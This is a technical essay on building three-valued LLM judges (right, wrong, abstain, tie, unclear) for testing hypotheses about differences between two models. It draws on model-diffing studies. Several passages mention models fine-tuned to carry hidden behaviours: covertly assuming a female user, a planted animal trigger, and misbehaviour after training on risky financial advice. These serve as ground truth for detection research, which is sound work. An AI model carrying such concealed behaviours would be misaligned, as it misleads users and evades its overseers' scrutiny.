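# Separating abstention from error in LLM judges of hypotheses about model behaviour

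## What the judge is asked to decide

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output against criteria that a researcher has put in the judge's prompt. Researchers use judges because they are cheaper and faster than human graders, and because early tests went well. In work by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks over 80% of the time. Judges' known biases include sensitivity to the order in which two responses appear and a preference for text they generated themselves. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also points out that good results for the most capable models do not establish that smaller local ones are as reliable.

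LLM judges often grade quality, for example by deciding which of two answers is better. A narrower task is to check an existing claim about how a model behaves, such as "Model A gives shorter answers than Model B", across several hundred prompts. The judge takes the prompts one at a time and reports whether the claim held on each. Many claims have no bearing on many prompts, so "yes" and "no" don't cover every case. This causes much of the difficulty in building such a judge or trusting its figures.

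### Hypotheses and where they come from

Here, a hypothesis is a plain-language claim about how a model behaves, or how two models differ, that a judge can test on individual items. The judge sees one item at a time, which is either a prompt with one response (single-response judging) or a prompt with one response from each of two models (comparative judging).

Many such hypotheses come from model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains the name by comparison with the software tool, which lets a programmer review an update to a million-line program by reading only the fifty lines that changed. Comparing models can reveal behaviour that a fixed test suite would miss because nobody thought to test for it. Model diffing originally meant comparing the two models' internal representations, and *Cross-Architecture Model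 Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the term that way. Another branch compares only what the models write, so it needs no access to their weights and also works on commercial models.

Several groups have built such output-only tools. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had an LLM read batches of paired responses and propose axes of difference, such as formal versus friendly. Other LLMs then scored which response was higher on each axis. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after an intervention such as knowledge editing. One LLM was given typically 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and wrote a hypothesis about them. A second LLM tested the hypothesis on held-out items, which had not been used to generate it, reading one response at a time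 without being told which model had written it.

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind let an agent write its own prompts to look for differences between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent's findings show roughly what hypotheses look like in practice. It reported that when asked for code to compute the nth Fibonacci number in O(log n) time, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used matrix exponentiation, while Gemini 3 Pro used fast doubling. It also reported that when a user wants an enthusiastic tone in a diary entry or a spoken script, Gemini 3 Pro often adds emojis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on capitals and exclamation marks.

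The team instructed the agent to specify both the behavioural difference and exactly when it occurs, so both hypotheses include a condition. A request for a pasta recipe therefore cannot count for or against the Fibonacci hypothesis. The condition may also be harder to get right than the behaviour. When the team planted behaviours with known triggers, their agent was much better at naming the behaviour than the trigger, though they caution that this might just reflect the triggers and behaviours they chose.

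### The design of Kempf and colleagues

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest version of the whole procedure, which it uses to compare two ways of generating hypotheses. The two models being compared answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. The prompts cover diverse topics and do not target any particular behaviour.

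One of the two generation methods uses only LLMs. An LLM lists the differences it sees in each pair of responses, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences across the dataset, and an LLM summarises each group as one hypothesis. The majority of the differences in a group determines the hypothesis's direction, meaning which model shows more of the behaviour. The pipeline discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. The other method passes the responses through a separate "reader" model equipped with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. This method picks the features that are active much more often on one model's responses than on the other's, and an LLM turns them into sentences. Both methods produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B".

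A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tests the hypotheses. It first checks them against the data that produced them, which removes any that don't fit that data. The main test uses responses to 500 held-out prompts, because a pattern found in 1,000 responses can occur there by chance.

Kempf and colleagues ran this on three pairs of models:

- Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, against a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model misbehave more widely.
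- Gemma-2-9b-it, against a copy fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman.
- The stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against a preview version from September 2025.

No one has a list of the true differences between two real models to check hypotheses against. Ground truth exists mainly where researchers create it, as the Google DeepMind team did by planting a behaviour through a hidden instruction or by comparing a model with itself. Elsewhere, an LLM judge reads the response pairs, because human experts cannot read hundreds of them for every hypothesis.

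### Three verdicts on one hypothesis

One hypothesis generated for the Qwen pair was that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". For each held-out item, Kempf and colleagues give the judge a description of that behaviour, the user's prompt and the two responses, but do not tell it which model the hypothesis is about. The judge picks the response that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. A program shuffles the responses beforehand and compares the judge's answer with the hypothesis afterwards.

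The result is the verdict. It is +1 if the hypothesis applies and is right, -1 if it applies and is wrong, and 0 if it does not apply. Three invented items show the difference:

| The user asks | Fine-tuned model | Original model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| how to invest a small inheritance | Put all of it into one new cryptocurrency and borrow to buy more | Keep some savings aside and spread the rest over index funds | +1 |
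| whether to drive after a strong sleeping pill | Do not drive before tomorrow | A short drive is fine if you feel awake | -1 |
| for a shopping list in French | A translation | A translation that differs in one word | 0 |

A directional verdict is +1 or -1. The hypothesis abstains on the translation item because it makes no claim that a shopping list could support or refute.

On the real held-out data, this hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4% (the share of all items with a directional verdict) and an accuracy of 100% (the share of directional verdicts that were +1). So the judge found the fine-tuned model's advice worse on about 17 of the 500 items and gave the other 480 or so a 0. This is roughly what one would expect from ordinary chatbot traffic, most of which gives a model little occasion to recommend anything dangerous. Another hypothesis about the same pair, that the fine-tuned model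 writes significantly shorter responses, had an accuracy of 94.2% and a much higher frequency of 82.6%, since nearly every prompt can test a claim about length.

### What a yes/no judge loses

The obvious way to build a judge is to ask it whether a response shows the behaviour and accept "yes" or "no". Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their judge read each response separately and marked whether it had the hypothesised property, and they then compared how often the property occurred in two models' responses. Kempf and colleagues adapted this method.

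A "no" from a yes/no judge can mean either that the hypothesis was wrong about the item or that the item could not test it. Suppose the hypothesis is "when users ask for financial advice, the model recommends something reckless", and the judge reads 100 responses from each of two models. Five of the first model's prompts ask for financial advice, and all five responses to them are reckless. All 100 of the second model's prompts ask for financial advice, and five of the responses are reckless. The hypothesis is right about the first model every time it applies, but wrong about the second 95% of the time. The yes/no judge returns 5 "yes" and 95 "no" for both models. A judge with three verdicts, +1 when the hypothesis is right, 0 when the item cannot test it and -1 when it is wrong, gives the first model five +1s and 95 zeros, and the second five +1s and 95 -1s.

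The same thing would happen to the harmful-advice hypothesis. It was right on every item that could test it, but if 0 were merged with -1, it would be counted as failing on 96.6% of items.

The merger does less damage to the comparison that Jiang and colleagues wanted to make. Both models answer the same prompts, so an irrelevant prompt tends to get a "no" for each and adds nothing to the difference between them. But it does shrink that difference as a percentage of all prompts. For instance, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other frontier models, by 20 percentage points. That figure depends on how many of the sampled chat prompts were ambiguous. If the sample were doubled by adding only unambiguous prompts, the gap would be about half as large, with no change in any model. The figure also doesn't show how often Grok-4 asks for clarification when a prompt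 is ambiguous, which is probably what a reader wants to know.

The Gemma pair shows how far this can go. Neither generation method found the assumption that the user is a woman, and Kempf and colleagues went back to see why. They had another LLM rate each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts for how likely it was to bring out a detectable assumption about gender, and only 57 reached 4 or more on a five-point scale. A yes/no judge run over all 1,000 responses would have returned "no" almost everywhere, and at least 900 of those answers would have come from prompts that gave the model little chance to show the behaviour. (In this case the remaining prompts were discouraging too. When the researchers sampled 200 responses per model to each of the 57, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time. But it takes the separation to find that out.)

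A "no" can also mean a third thing, that the judge could not tell. Jiang and colleagues instruct the judge to answer "NO" if unsure. Judge uncertainty differs from abstention and can occur without it. On the shopping list, the hypothesis abstains, and the judge can be quite certain of that. If the two models instead recommend different doses of an obscure drug, the harmful-advice hypothesis plainly applies, but the judge may have no idea which dose is dangerous. Such an item needs its own label. Moving to three values does not by itself provide one. Kempf and colleagues' judge prompt assigns the same answer to insufficient evidence and inapplicable hypotheses, and Dunlap and colleagues give 0 to ties, to inapplicable axes and to cases where a judge changes its answer when the responses swap places.

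### A predictor that may decline to predict

We can treat a hypothesis as a predictor. For each item, it either predicts which of the two responses shows more of the behaviour (or, when there is only one response, that the behaviour is present) or makes no prediction. Two separate measures describe how good it is: how often it makes a prediction, and how often those predictions are right.

Machine learning has long studied predictors like this. A classifier with a reject option may refuse to label a case, and *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) traces the idea back at least to Chow's work of 1957. Users of such classifiers report coverage, the share of cases the classifier accepts, alongside accuracy on the accepted cases. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) explains that there is a trade-off between the two, because the classifier can raise its accuracy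 only by rejecting more of the cases it would have got wrong.

A closer parallel is the labelling function, a simple rule that assigns rough labels to data. In *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), each rule outputs 1 or -1 for one of two classes, or 0 to abstain, and its accuracy is measured only on the cases where it does not abstain. The signs there name a class, whereas in a verdict they record whether the prediction was right. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) applied such rules to pairs of responses to guess which one people had preferred. Its length rule abstains when two responses are equally long or when their lengths fall beyond preset cut-offs. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, the rule made a choice on 88.54% of pairs and was right on 52.36% of those, barely better than chance. On another dataset, the same kind of rule was right almost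 70% of the time. Both numbers depend on the dataset as well as the rule, just as a hypothesis's frequency and accuracy always depend on the set of prompts.

A hypothesis that abstains is only partly like a classifier with a reject option. The classifier abstains when its confidence is low, and its designer can move the threshold. A hypothesis abstains when its wording does not cover the item, so there is no threshold to move. A length rule also computes its own abstentions, but when the hypothesis is an English sentence, the judge has to work out from the wording whether it made any claim about the item, and then whether the claim was right. Over-commitment is a directional verdict where 0 was correct, and it makes a hypothesis look more widely applicable than it is. Over-abstention is a 0 where a directional verdict was correct. It makes the behaviour look rarer and, if the lost verdicts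 were mostly -1, also makes the hypothesis look more accurate.

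## Deciding what counts as correct, wrong and absent

Someone has to decide what each verdict means before the judge's prompt is written. The 0 verdict causes most of the problems because it easily becomes a catch-all for everything that is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

### Five situations that end up as 0

The emoji hypothesis from Google DeepMind's comparison, reworded so that a comparative judge can test it, is that Gemini 3 Pro uses more emojis than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the user wants an enthusiastic tone. The judge can end up without a winner for at least five different reasons.

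| Situation | Invented example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is out of scope | The user wants a bug fixed in a Python function | 0 |
| The behaviour is absent from both responses | The user wants an excited diary entry, and neither response contains an emoji | 0 |
| The behaviour is equally present in both | Both diary entries contain three emojis | Tie |
| The evidence is unclear | One entry has two emojis, the other has four typed smileys such as ":-)", and nobody has decided whether those count | Unclear |
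| The judge's output is missing or unreadable | The judge writes a paragraph about tone where the program expects a label | Nothing yet: rerun the judge |

In comparative judging, a judge can give a 0 both when the prompt is out of scope and when the behaviour is absent from both responses, because neither case favours one model over the other. But if a hundred users ask for an excited diary entry and neither model ever uses an emoji, that counts against the hypothesis, while a hundred Python questions don't test it at all. Having the judge also record whether the prompt met the condition takes little extra work and lets a researcher count these zeros separately.

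A missing or unreadable output is a fault in the measurement and is not evidence about the hypothesis. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, requires the judge to answer in a fixed JSON format. It retries any answer that breaks the format and reports an evaluation failure if the answer still can't be parsed. Parsing failures matter more when the judge handles several hypotheses in one call. Kempf and colleagues send up to ten at a time and expect a single JSON object back, so one misplaced bracket could make all ten verdicts unreadable. A program that silently recorded unreadable verdicts as 0s would understate how often each hypothesis holds.

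If a model's response is missing, someone has to check whether the data pipeline lost the text or the model produced nothing, because rerunning the judge won't help. Kempf and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Gemma model sometimes gave incomplete or repetitive output, so an empty response may be the behaviour a hypothesis is about.

### Where ties go

Kempf and colleagues define 0 to mean that a behaviour is absent from both responses. But under their prompt, the judge may answer "N/A", which becomes 0, if the hypothesis is out of scope for both responses, if a text is missing or empty, or if the responses are still indistinguishable after four tie-breaking rules. The definition therefore doesn't cover a true tie, where neither model is the right answer, but the prompt leads to it being scored the same as absence.

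Under the tie-breaking rules, by contrast, the judge should prefer, for example, the response that shows the behaviour more consistently or more directly, and answer "N/A" only when nothing separates the two. This presumably turns many near-ties into directional verdicts.

For common behaviours, the treatment of ties can affect the result more than the models' behaviour does. Suppose the hypothesis is that Model A uses more headings than Model B. Both models use headings on the same 80 of 100 prompts, and neither uses them on the other 20. Of those 80 prompts, Model A uses more headings on 20, Model B uses more on 10, and the two use headings to the same extent on 50.

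| Treatment of the 50 ties | +1 | -1 | 0 | Tie | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code them 0 | 20 | 10 | 70 | – | 30% | 67% |
| Make the judge pick a side (assume it splits them evenly) | 45 | 35 | 20 | – | 80% | 56% |
| Code them -1, since A did not use more | 20 | 60 | 20 | – | 80% | 25% |
| Give them their own label | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 67% |

The same 100 pairs of responses give a frequency of 30% or 80%, and an accuracy anywhere between 25% and 67%, depending on how ties are coded. Coding ties as -1 makes some sense, because "more" is false when the responses are equal. But the opposite hypothesis, that Model B uses more headings, then also gets a -1 for each tie, so accuracy is useless for deciding between the two. Coding ties as 0 gives a reasonable figure for how often the models differ, but a reader will probably take it to mean that headings are fairly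 rare, when both models use them on four prompts out of five.

A separate label for ties leaves frequency and accuracy unchanged and adds the missing fact that half of the items were ties. It's also safer, because anyone who prefers to merge ties with 0 can do so afterwards in one line of code, whereas separating them later means running the judge again.

Ties may well affect some of the published numbers. Kempf and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite structures its responses with clear formatting, headings and distinct sections. The hypothesis had a frequency of 87.4% and an accuracy of 70.0%. Most responses from either version probably have some structure, so the tie-breaking rules could have decided many near-ties, but the two figures don't show how many.

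Another hypothesis, that the preview version uses more tables, had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%. The researchers checked the judge with a text search, which found tables in 13.9% of the preview version's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's. They take the rough match as a sign that their frequency measure captures real rates of behaviour. That seems right for tables, but the stable version rarely produces them, so ties are rare and the check is weak evidence that the measure works for a hypothesis about headings.

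### Unclear and mixed evidence

Allowing an "unclear" label also means deciding how to count it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework in which a judge grades one response against a list of criteria. The judge can mark each criterion MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, and the user chooses whether to skip a CANNOT_ASSESS, score it zero, give it partial credit or treat it as a fail. If the judge marks six of ten equally weighted criteria MET, two UNMET and two CANNOT_ASSESS, skipping the last two gives a score of 6/8, or 75%, while scoring them zero gives 60%. Neither is obviously the right number. With only MET and UNMET available, the judge would have had to guess on those two criteria, and nobody would know there had been a choice about how to count them.

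Some items have plenty of evidence on both sides. For example, if the hypothesis is that Model A's responses are more structured, Model A might use more headings on one prompt while Model B uses more numbered lists. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, built a benchmark from conflicts like this. Their judges compare two responses to a small task on five pass/fail criteria. In one item, where the task is to compare 66 with 11, one response is complete but not concise, the other is concise but not complete, and they are equal on the other three criteria. Under the strict rule in the prompt, a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so this pair has no winner. In some runs the judge has to label both conflicts and exact equality as TIE, and in others it can choose between UNDERDETERMINED and EQUAL.

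The separate labels are more useful because a researcher can resolve a conflict but not an equality. Pan and colleagues express this with a weighted sum. Let x_k be the difference between the responses on criterion k (+1 if the first is better, -1 if the second is better, 0 if they are equal), and let w_k be the weight of that criterion, with positive weights that add up to 1. The overall difference is then

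$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where d is the number of criteria. If the differences include both +1 and -1, the sign of the sum depends on the weights, so a researcher can settle the item by deciding that headings matter more than lists. If every difference is 0, the sum is 0 whatever the weights are.

Kempf and colleagues' prompt contains a rule of this sort. The judge breaks each hypothesis into concrete criteria and prefers the response that clearly satisfies more of them, which amounts to a majority vote. Writing the rule down lets readers see the basis for the verdicts, even if another sensible rule would have changed some of them. If the prompt leaves the rule out, the judge may still apply one. Pan and colleagues found judges following the majority even when the prompt explicitly banned it.

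### How fact-checkers label missing evidence

Builders of fact-checking datasets met a similar problem some years earlier. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. Annotators then labelled each claim as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, using NotEnoughInfo if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it.

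A fact-checker who doesn't have a "not enough evidence" label, or doesn't use it, is in the same position as a judge that can only answer yes or no. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. They note that many of these organisations mark a claim as refuted just because no supporting evidence exists. They told their annotators to label such claims "not enough evidence", whatever the original verdict.

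They also added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which the sources disagree, and claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. In the training data, 6.4% of claims have this label and 9.2% have "not enough evidence". Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gives a good reason to keep them apart, which is that they call for different repairs. Searching for more evidence may help where there isn't enough, but where the evidence conflicts, nothing was missing. The same goes for judges of model behaviour. If the judge doesn't know which of two drug doses is dangerous, a reference text would probably help. If one response has more headings and the other more lists, the hypothesis itself needs work. (Offering the label is only half the job, since Xu found that LLM judges often pick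 a side anyway.)

"Not enough evidence" is closer to "unclear" than to 0, because the claim applies to the world but the annotator cannot establish whether it is true. Fact-checkers look for evidence that bears on one particular claim, so they have little need for a label that means "irrelevant". The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition that Thorne and colleagues describe, did have such a label, which is closer to 0. Given a claim and a news article, a system had to decide whether the article supports the claim, refutes it, reports it neutrally or is irrelevant to it.

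The two datasets' guidelines also treat the claim "Shakira is Canadian" differently. Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues wanted the label NotEnoughInfo, because people can hold two citizenships, and would accept Refuted only on more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow Refuted, because so much information about her is available that a link to Canada would have turned up. Both positions are defensible and, more importantly, each team decided how far missing evidence counts against a claim and wrote that into its guidelines.

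A judge of model behaviour also needs a rule for when the response doesn't show the behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model double-checks its arithmetic, and the response contains only the final answer. If "double-checks" means that the response shows a check, the verdict is -1. If it includes checks that the model doesn't show, the response doesn't contain enough evidence to decide, and the item is unclear.

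### Judging one response at a time

With a single response there is no winner to pick, so the labels need different definitions. The usual solution is to split the hypothesis into a trigger, which is the condition under which it makes a prediction, and a behaviour, which is what it predicts. Google DeepMind's agent reported, for instance, that when a user asks for a script from scratch, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often follows the code with the heading "Key improvements and explanations:". The judge can then work from a small table:

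| Trigger: the user asks for a script from scratch | Behaviour: the heading follows the code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Yes | No | -1 |
| No | Yes or no | 0 |

If the heading appears after a bug fix, the verdict is still 0, because the hypothesis doesn't cover bug fixes. The word "only" would change this. According to another of the agent's findings, Gemini 3 Pro offers crisis helplines only when the user explicitly mentions self-harm. A response that offers a helpline to someone who asks about weapons and never mentions self-harm counts against that hypothesis. An "only when" claim is easier to treat as two hypotheses, one for prompts that meet the condition and one for prompts that don't.

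An absent behaviour therefore scores -1 in single-response judging if the trigger is present, and 0 in comparative judging if neither response shows it. This difference can hide a mistake in the hypothesis. In one experiment, Google DeepMind altered a model to reverse its usual Python indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indents Python code by four spaces and the other by two. It missed the animal trigger and got no credit for that part.

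If a researcher tests that hypothesis on Python prompts that don't mention animals, both models will presumably indent by four spaces. A comparative judge finds two-space indentation in neither response and returns 0, so these items don't affect the hypothesis's accuracy. A judge that reads only the altered model's responses returns -1 every time, and the researcher soon notices that a condition is missing.

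Frequency also has a different meaning in single-response judging. The trigger alone determines whether an item gets a directional verdict, so frequency is the share of prompts that meet the trigger, which is the same for any model. Of the 50 prompts in Google DeepMind's seed set, all 50 (100%) were in English, 34 (68%) gave a direct command, 22 (44%) contained a number, 6 (12%) used quotation marks to highlight text, 4 (8%) mentioned an animal and none (0%) had spelling errors. A perfect judge would report these percentages as the frequencies of hypotheses with those triggers, whether the behaviour was replying in French or avoiding the letter "e". It would have no accuracy to report for the spelling-error trigger, because no item would have a directional verdict.

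Only accuracy describes the model here. But in comparative judging, frequency depends on both the prompts and how often either model shows the behaviour, so frequencies from the two designs are not comparable. A small complication arises when part of the trigger lies in the response. For example, a hypothesis about indentation can be tested only on responses that contain code, so a model that writes code more readily provides more chances to test it.

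### Hypotheses without a trigger

Some hypotheses are meant to hold for every response. Google DeepMind's agent found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ends all of its responses with an extra newline. Every response has an ending, so every item can test this hypothesis. A single-response judge will therefore almost never return 0, and frequency will be close to 100%. The judge is in effect a yes/no judge, which does no harm here because "no" can only mean that the hypothesis was wrong.

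The few remaining zeros are items where the behaviour could not appear. For example, if the hypothesis is that a model writes in British English and the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the answer "Canberra" is spelled the same in British and American English. Strictly speaking, then, even this hypothesis has a trigger, which is that the response contains at least one word or phrase that differs between the two varieties.

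A good hypothesis can have low accuracy if it leaves out a hidden trigger. Suppose someone rewrites the finding about tables as a claim for single-response judging, "the preview version uses tables". Going by the text search, a perfect judge would return +1 on 13.9% of the preview version's responses and -1 on the other 86.1%. The hypothesis would then have an accuracy of 13.9%, down from 96.5% for the comparative version, even though the model hasn't changed. The researcher can either stay with comparative judging or find a trigger that makes tables likely, such as a request to compare several products on several points.

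### Rewriting a vague hypothesis

Many hypotheses written by an LLM are too vague to be judged correct or wrong. The fact-checkers had the same problem with claims and handled it in different ways. Thorne and colleagues excluded the 6.63% of their claims that annotators had flagged as too vague or ambiguous. The annotators also agreed to flag words such as "many", "rarely" and "popular", whose meaning evidence cannot settle. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotators repair claims where they could. For example, the annotators turned "Is Florida doing five times better than New Jersey?" into a statement about COVID-19 deaths per million people. Repair is usually the better choice for hypotheses about models, since a badly worded hypothesis may still reflect a real difference.

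The aim is a wording under which someone can assign every label. One way to get there is as follows:

1. Write the trigger and the behaviour as separate sentences. If there is no trigger, ask on which prompts the behaviour could not possibly appear, and exclude those.
2. Delete "often", "frequently" and "tends to". The judge sees one item and cannot know what happens often. Accuracy will show that later.
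3. Split hypotheses that bundle several behaviours together. One of Kempf and colleagues' hypotheses combined a greater use of certain pronouns with the promotion of aggressive growth strategies. If the parts really can't be separated, write a rule for mixed results. Schlichtkrull and colleagues have one: if one part of a claim is refuted and the other lacks evidence, the whole claim is refuted, but if one part is supported and the other lacks evidence, the whole claim lacks evidence.
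4. List the borderline cases, and say which of them count.
5. Write an example item for each label. If no conceivable response would earn a -1, the hypothesis cannot fail and there is no point in judging it.
6. Have two people label a few dozen real items separately, and go back to step 4 wherever they disagree. These items should come from the data that produced the hypothesis, because rewording it after a look at the held-out items would spoil them as a test.

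The hidden behaviour of the fine-tuned Gemma model makes a good example. The obvious wording is:

> **Before:** The model assumes that the user is a woman.

Kempf and colleagues had a judge look for this in single responses, some of them written for a travel guide to Morocco. One response recommended modest dress "especially for women", and the judge decided that it assumed a female user. Another used the same phrase for nearly the same advice, and the judge called it neutral. The judge was inconsistent partly because the wording doesn't settle whether advice to women in general counts. The wording also leaves unclear whether a response with no clue to the user's gender, such as one about sorting algorithms, should get a 0 or a -1.

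> **After:** *Trigger:* the user has not indicated their gender and asks for advice for themselves on a topic where advice commonly differs for men and women, such as clothes. *Behaviour:* the response addresses the user as a woman, or gives only advice meant for women. Remarks about women in general, such as "especially for women", do not count.

For the prompt "What should I wear to a wedding?", a response that suggests only dresses gets a +1, and one that covers both suits and dresses gets a -1. If the response suggests only a silk jumpsuit, two sensible people might disagree about whether the advice is meant for women, so it is unclear. The sorting algorithm gets a 0.

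The Morocco responses also get a 0. The user asked for a guidebook article, so "you" in the response means the guidebook's readers, and it is hard to infer whom the model takes the user to be. The new wording is much narrower than the old one, and its trigger will be rare in ordinary chat traffic. Getting a usable accuracy figure for it will require collecting prompts that ask for this kind of advice.

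## Writing a three-valued judge

Kempf and colleagues print their judge's prompt in full, so it makes a convenient starting point. Most of the procedure around it is worth copying, but the rule on when the judge may decline to pick a response needs care.

### From two responses to a verdict

Each call to the judge contains the user's prompt, both responses and up to ten hypotheses, labelled H1 to H10. The judge needs the prompt because it usually contains the trigger, and because the meaning of a response can depend on the question. Kempf and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should do it", which is fine after "Should I help my friend?" and alarming after "Should I hurt my friend?"

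The hypotheses contain no model names, because a judge that could see the expected answer might lean towards it, especially on close items. Before the LLM-based pipeline groups similar differences, it replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder and stores separately which model each difference was about. The judge therefore reads something like "Provides short and concise answers" without being told that this is supposed to describe Model A. Hypotheses written by hand need the same treatment, which includes deleting phrases such as "the fine-tuned model". Responses can also reveal which model wrote them by naming its developer. The prompt forbids the judge to infer which model wrote what, but it's safer to replace such names before the judge sees them.

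For each item, the program swaps the two responses with 50% probability. Otherwise, a judge that tends to pick the first response would favour whichever model always came first.

The judge answers with a JSON object that gives 1, 2 or "N/A" for each hypothesis. It has to return exactly the labels it received, so the program can tell if one is missing. The program then undoes the swap and compares the judge's pick with the stored direction. For a hypothesis that favours Model A, the conversion is:

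| Shown first | Judge's answer | Response picked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | Model A's | +1 |
| Model A | 2 | Model B's | -1 |
| Model B | 1 | Model B's | -1 |
| Model B | 2 | Model A's | +1 |
| Either | "N/A" | None | 0 |

The judge never outputs +1 or -1 itself, so it can't confuse "response 2 shows the behaviour" with "the hypothesis is wrong". But it's easy to introduce a bug in the conversion. If the program doesn't undo the swap, about half of the directional verdicts change sign and every hypothesis ends up with an accuracy near 50%, including the one about shorter responses, which should have 94.2%. A few test items with an obvious answer, such as a one-line response against a full page, will catch this bug if the program runs them in both orders.

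Some of the prompt's other rules suit most hypotheses but not all. One rule forbids the judge to use outside knowledge. But one hypothesis for the Qwen pair was that the fine-tuned model frequently gives factually incorrect or unsupported information, and the judge returned a directional verdict for it on 39.1% of items, with an accuracy of 71.3%. Without outside knowledge, the judge could only have spotted errors that contradicted something else in the text. It probably used outside knowledge anyway, but we can't check because the prompt also forbids it to explain its answers. Another rule is to prefer consistent, global evidence to "small artifacts". That makes sense for hypotheses about tone, but less so for another hypothesis Kempf and colleagues tested, about the pipe and hyphen characters in Markdown tables.

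The paper describes the judge as answering "Model A", "Model B" or "neither", but the printed prompt uses 1, 2 and "N/A". This may just be a simplification, but anyone reusing the prompt should first compare it with the released code.

### Tie-breakers that favour directional verdicts

If neither response clearly satisfies more of a hypothesis's criteria, the judge has to work through four tie-breakers in order:

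1. If only one response explicitly violates the hypothesis, prefer the other.
2. If both partly fit, prefer the one that fits more consistently throughout.
3. If they are still close, prefer the one that shows the behaviour more directly.
4. If they are still tied, prefer the one with fewer contradictions of the hypothesis.

Two responses from different models will nearly always differ on at least one of these, so few close pairs should reach "N/A".

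The first tie-breaker can even produce a winner when neither response shows the behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is "Uses a formal tone" and the user asks for a Python function. One response is only code, and the other is the same code under the line "Here you go, buddy!" Neither is formal, so by the paper's definition the verdict should be 0. But the second response violates the hypothesis, so the tie-breaker picks the first and credits its model with a formal tone.

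The prompt is also inconsistent about when "N/A" is allowed. Its opening paragraph lists insufficient evidence as one of the grounds, but a later rule allows "N/A" *only* for out-of-scope hypotheses, missing texts and unbroken ties. The judge must also apply the tie-breakers before choosing "N/A", with no exception for out-of-scope hypotheses. A judge that followed this literally would look for a winner even where the hypothesis doesn't apply.

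In practice, the judge does abstain. It gave the harmful-advice hypothesis a 0 on 96.6% of items, which it couldn't have done if the tie-breakers always forced a choice. The pressure towards a directional verdict is probably strongest for broad hypotheses about style or structure, where almost any two responses differ a little.

One argument for pressing the judge to pick a model is that a judge that is free to abstain may do so whenever a comparison is hard, which could hide a small but real difference between the models. If the judge picks roughly at random on true near-ties, the extra verdicts pull accuracy towards 50% but don't create a false difference. A consistent bias can create one. For example, if the judge tends to see more of any behaviour in a longer response, most near-ties will go to the model that writes more, and hypotheses that have nothing to do with length will look right.

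### How four other judges treat a hypothesis that doesn't apply

The yes/no judge that Jiang and colleagues use reads one hypothesis and one response at a time, and writes three to five sentences of reasoning before it answers. If a response comes close to having the property, the judge must also describe a version that would have it, which makes its threshold explicit.

A judge's written reasons can show why it is inconsistent, which its labels alone cannot. When Kempf and colleagues' judge disagreed with itself over the phrase "especially for women" in two travel guides, its reasons showed that it had treated the phrase as a hint about the user's gender in one guide and as a "cultural consideration" in the other.

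Jiang and colleagues' judge is poorly suited to conditional hypotheses. Its prompt template omits the user's prompt, so the judge has to guess from the response whether a trigger was met. The template also includes an instruction to ignore anything in the hypothesis about a "user" or an "assistant". This does little harm to their own hypotheses, many of which describe only the response, but it could remove the condition from one that begins "When the user mentions an animal".

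Judging responses separately does have advantages. There is no order to worry about, and the cost grows more slowly with the number of models. With ten models, the judge reads ten responses per prompt, whereas comparing every model with every other takes 45 comparisons. If we combine the answers for two responses to the same prompt, we can also tell a tie from an absence:

| Model A's response | Model B's response | Result for "A does this more" |
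|---|---|---|
| YES | NO | +1 |
| NO | YES | -1 |
| YES | YES | Tie, or a difference in degree |
| NO | NO | Absent from both, or out of scope |

The third row is the weak point, because one emoji and ten emojis both count as a YES. A hypothesis about "shorter" responses doesn't work unless someone sets a length in advance. Telling the judge to answer NO when unsure can also create false directional verdicts. If the judge is sure that one response has the property and unsure about the other, the pair is scored +1 or -1. Jiang and colleagues compare totals rather than reading much into single pairs, but they call a difference valid if it exceeds 1%. On 1,000 prompts that is just over ten responses, which chance could easily produce for a common property.

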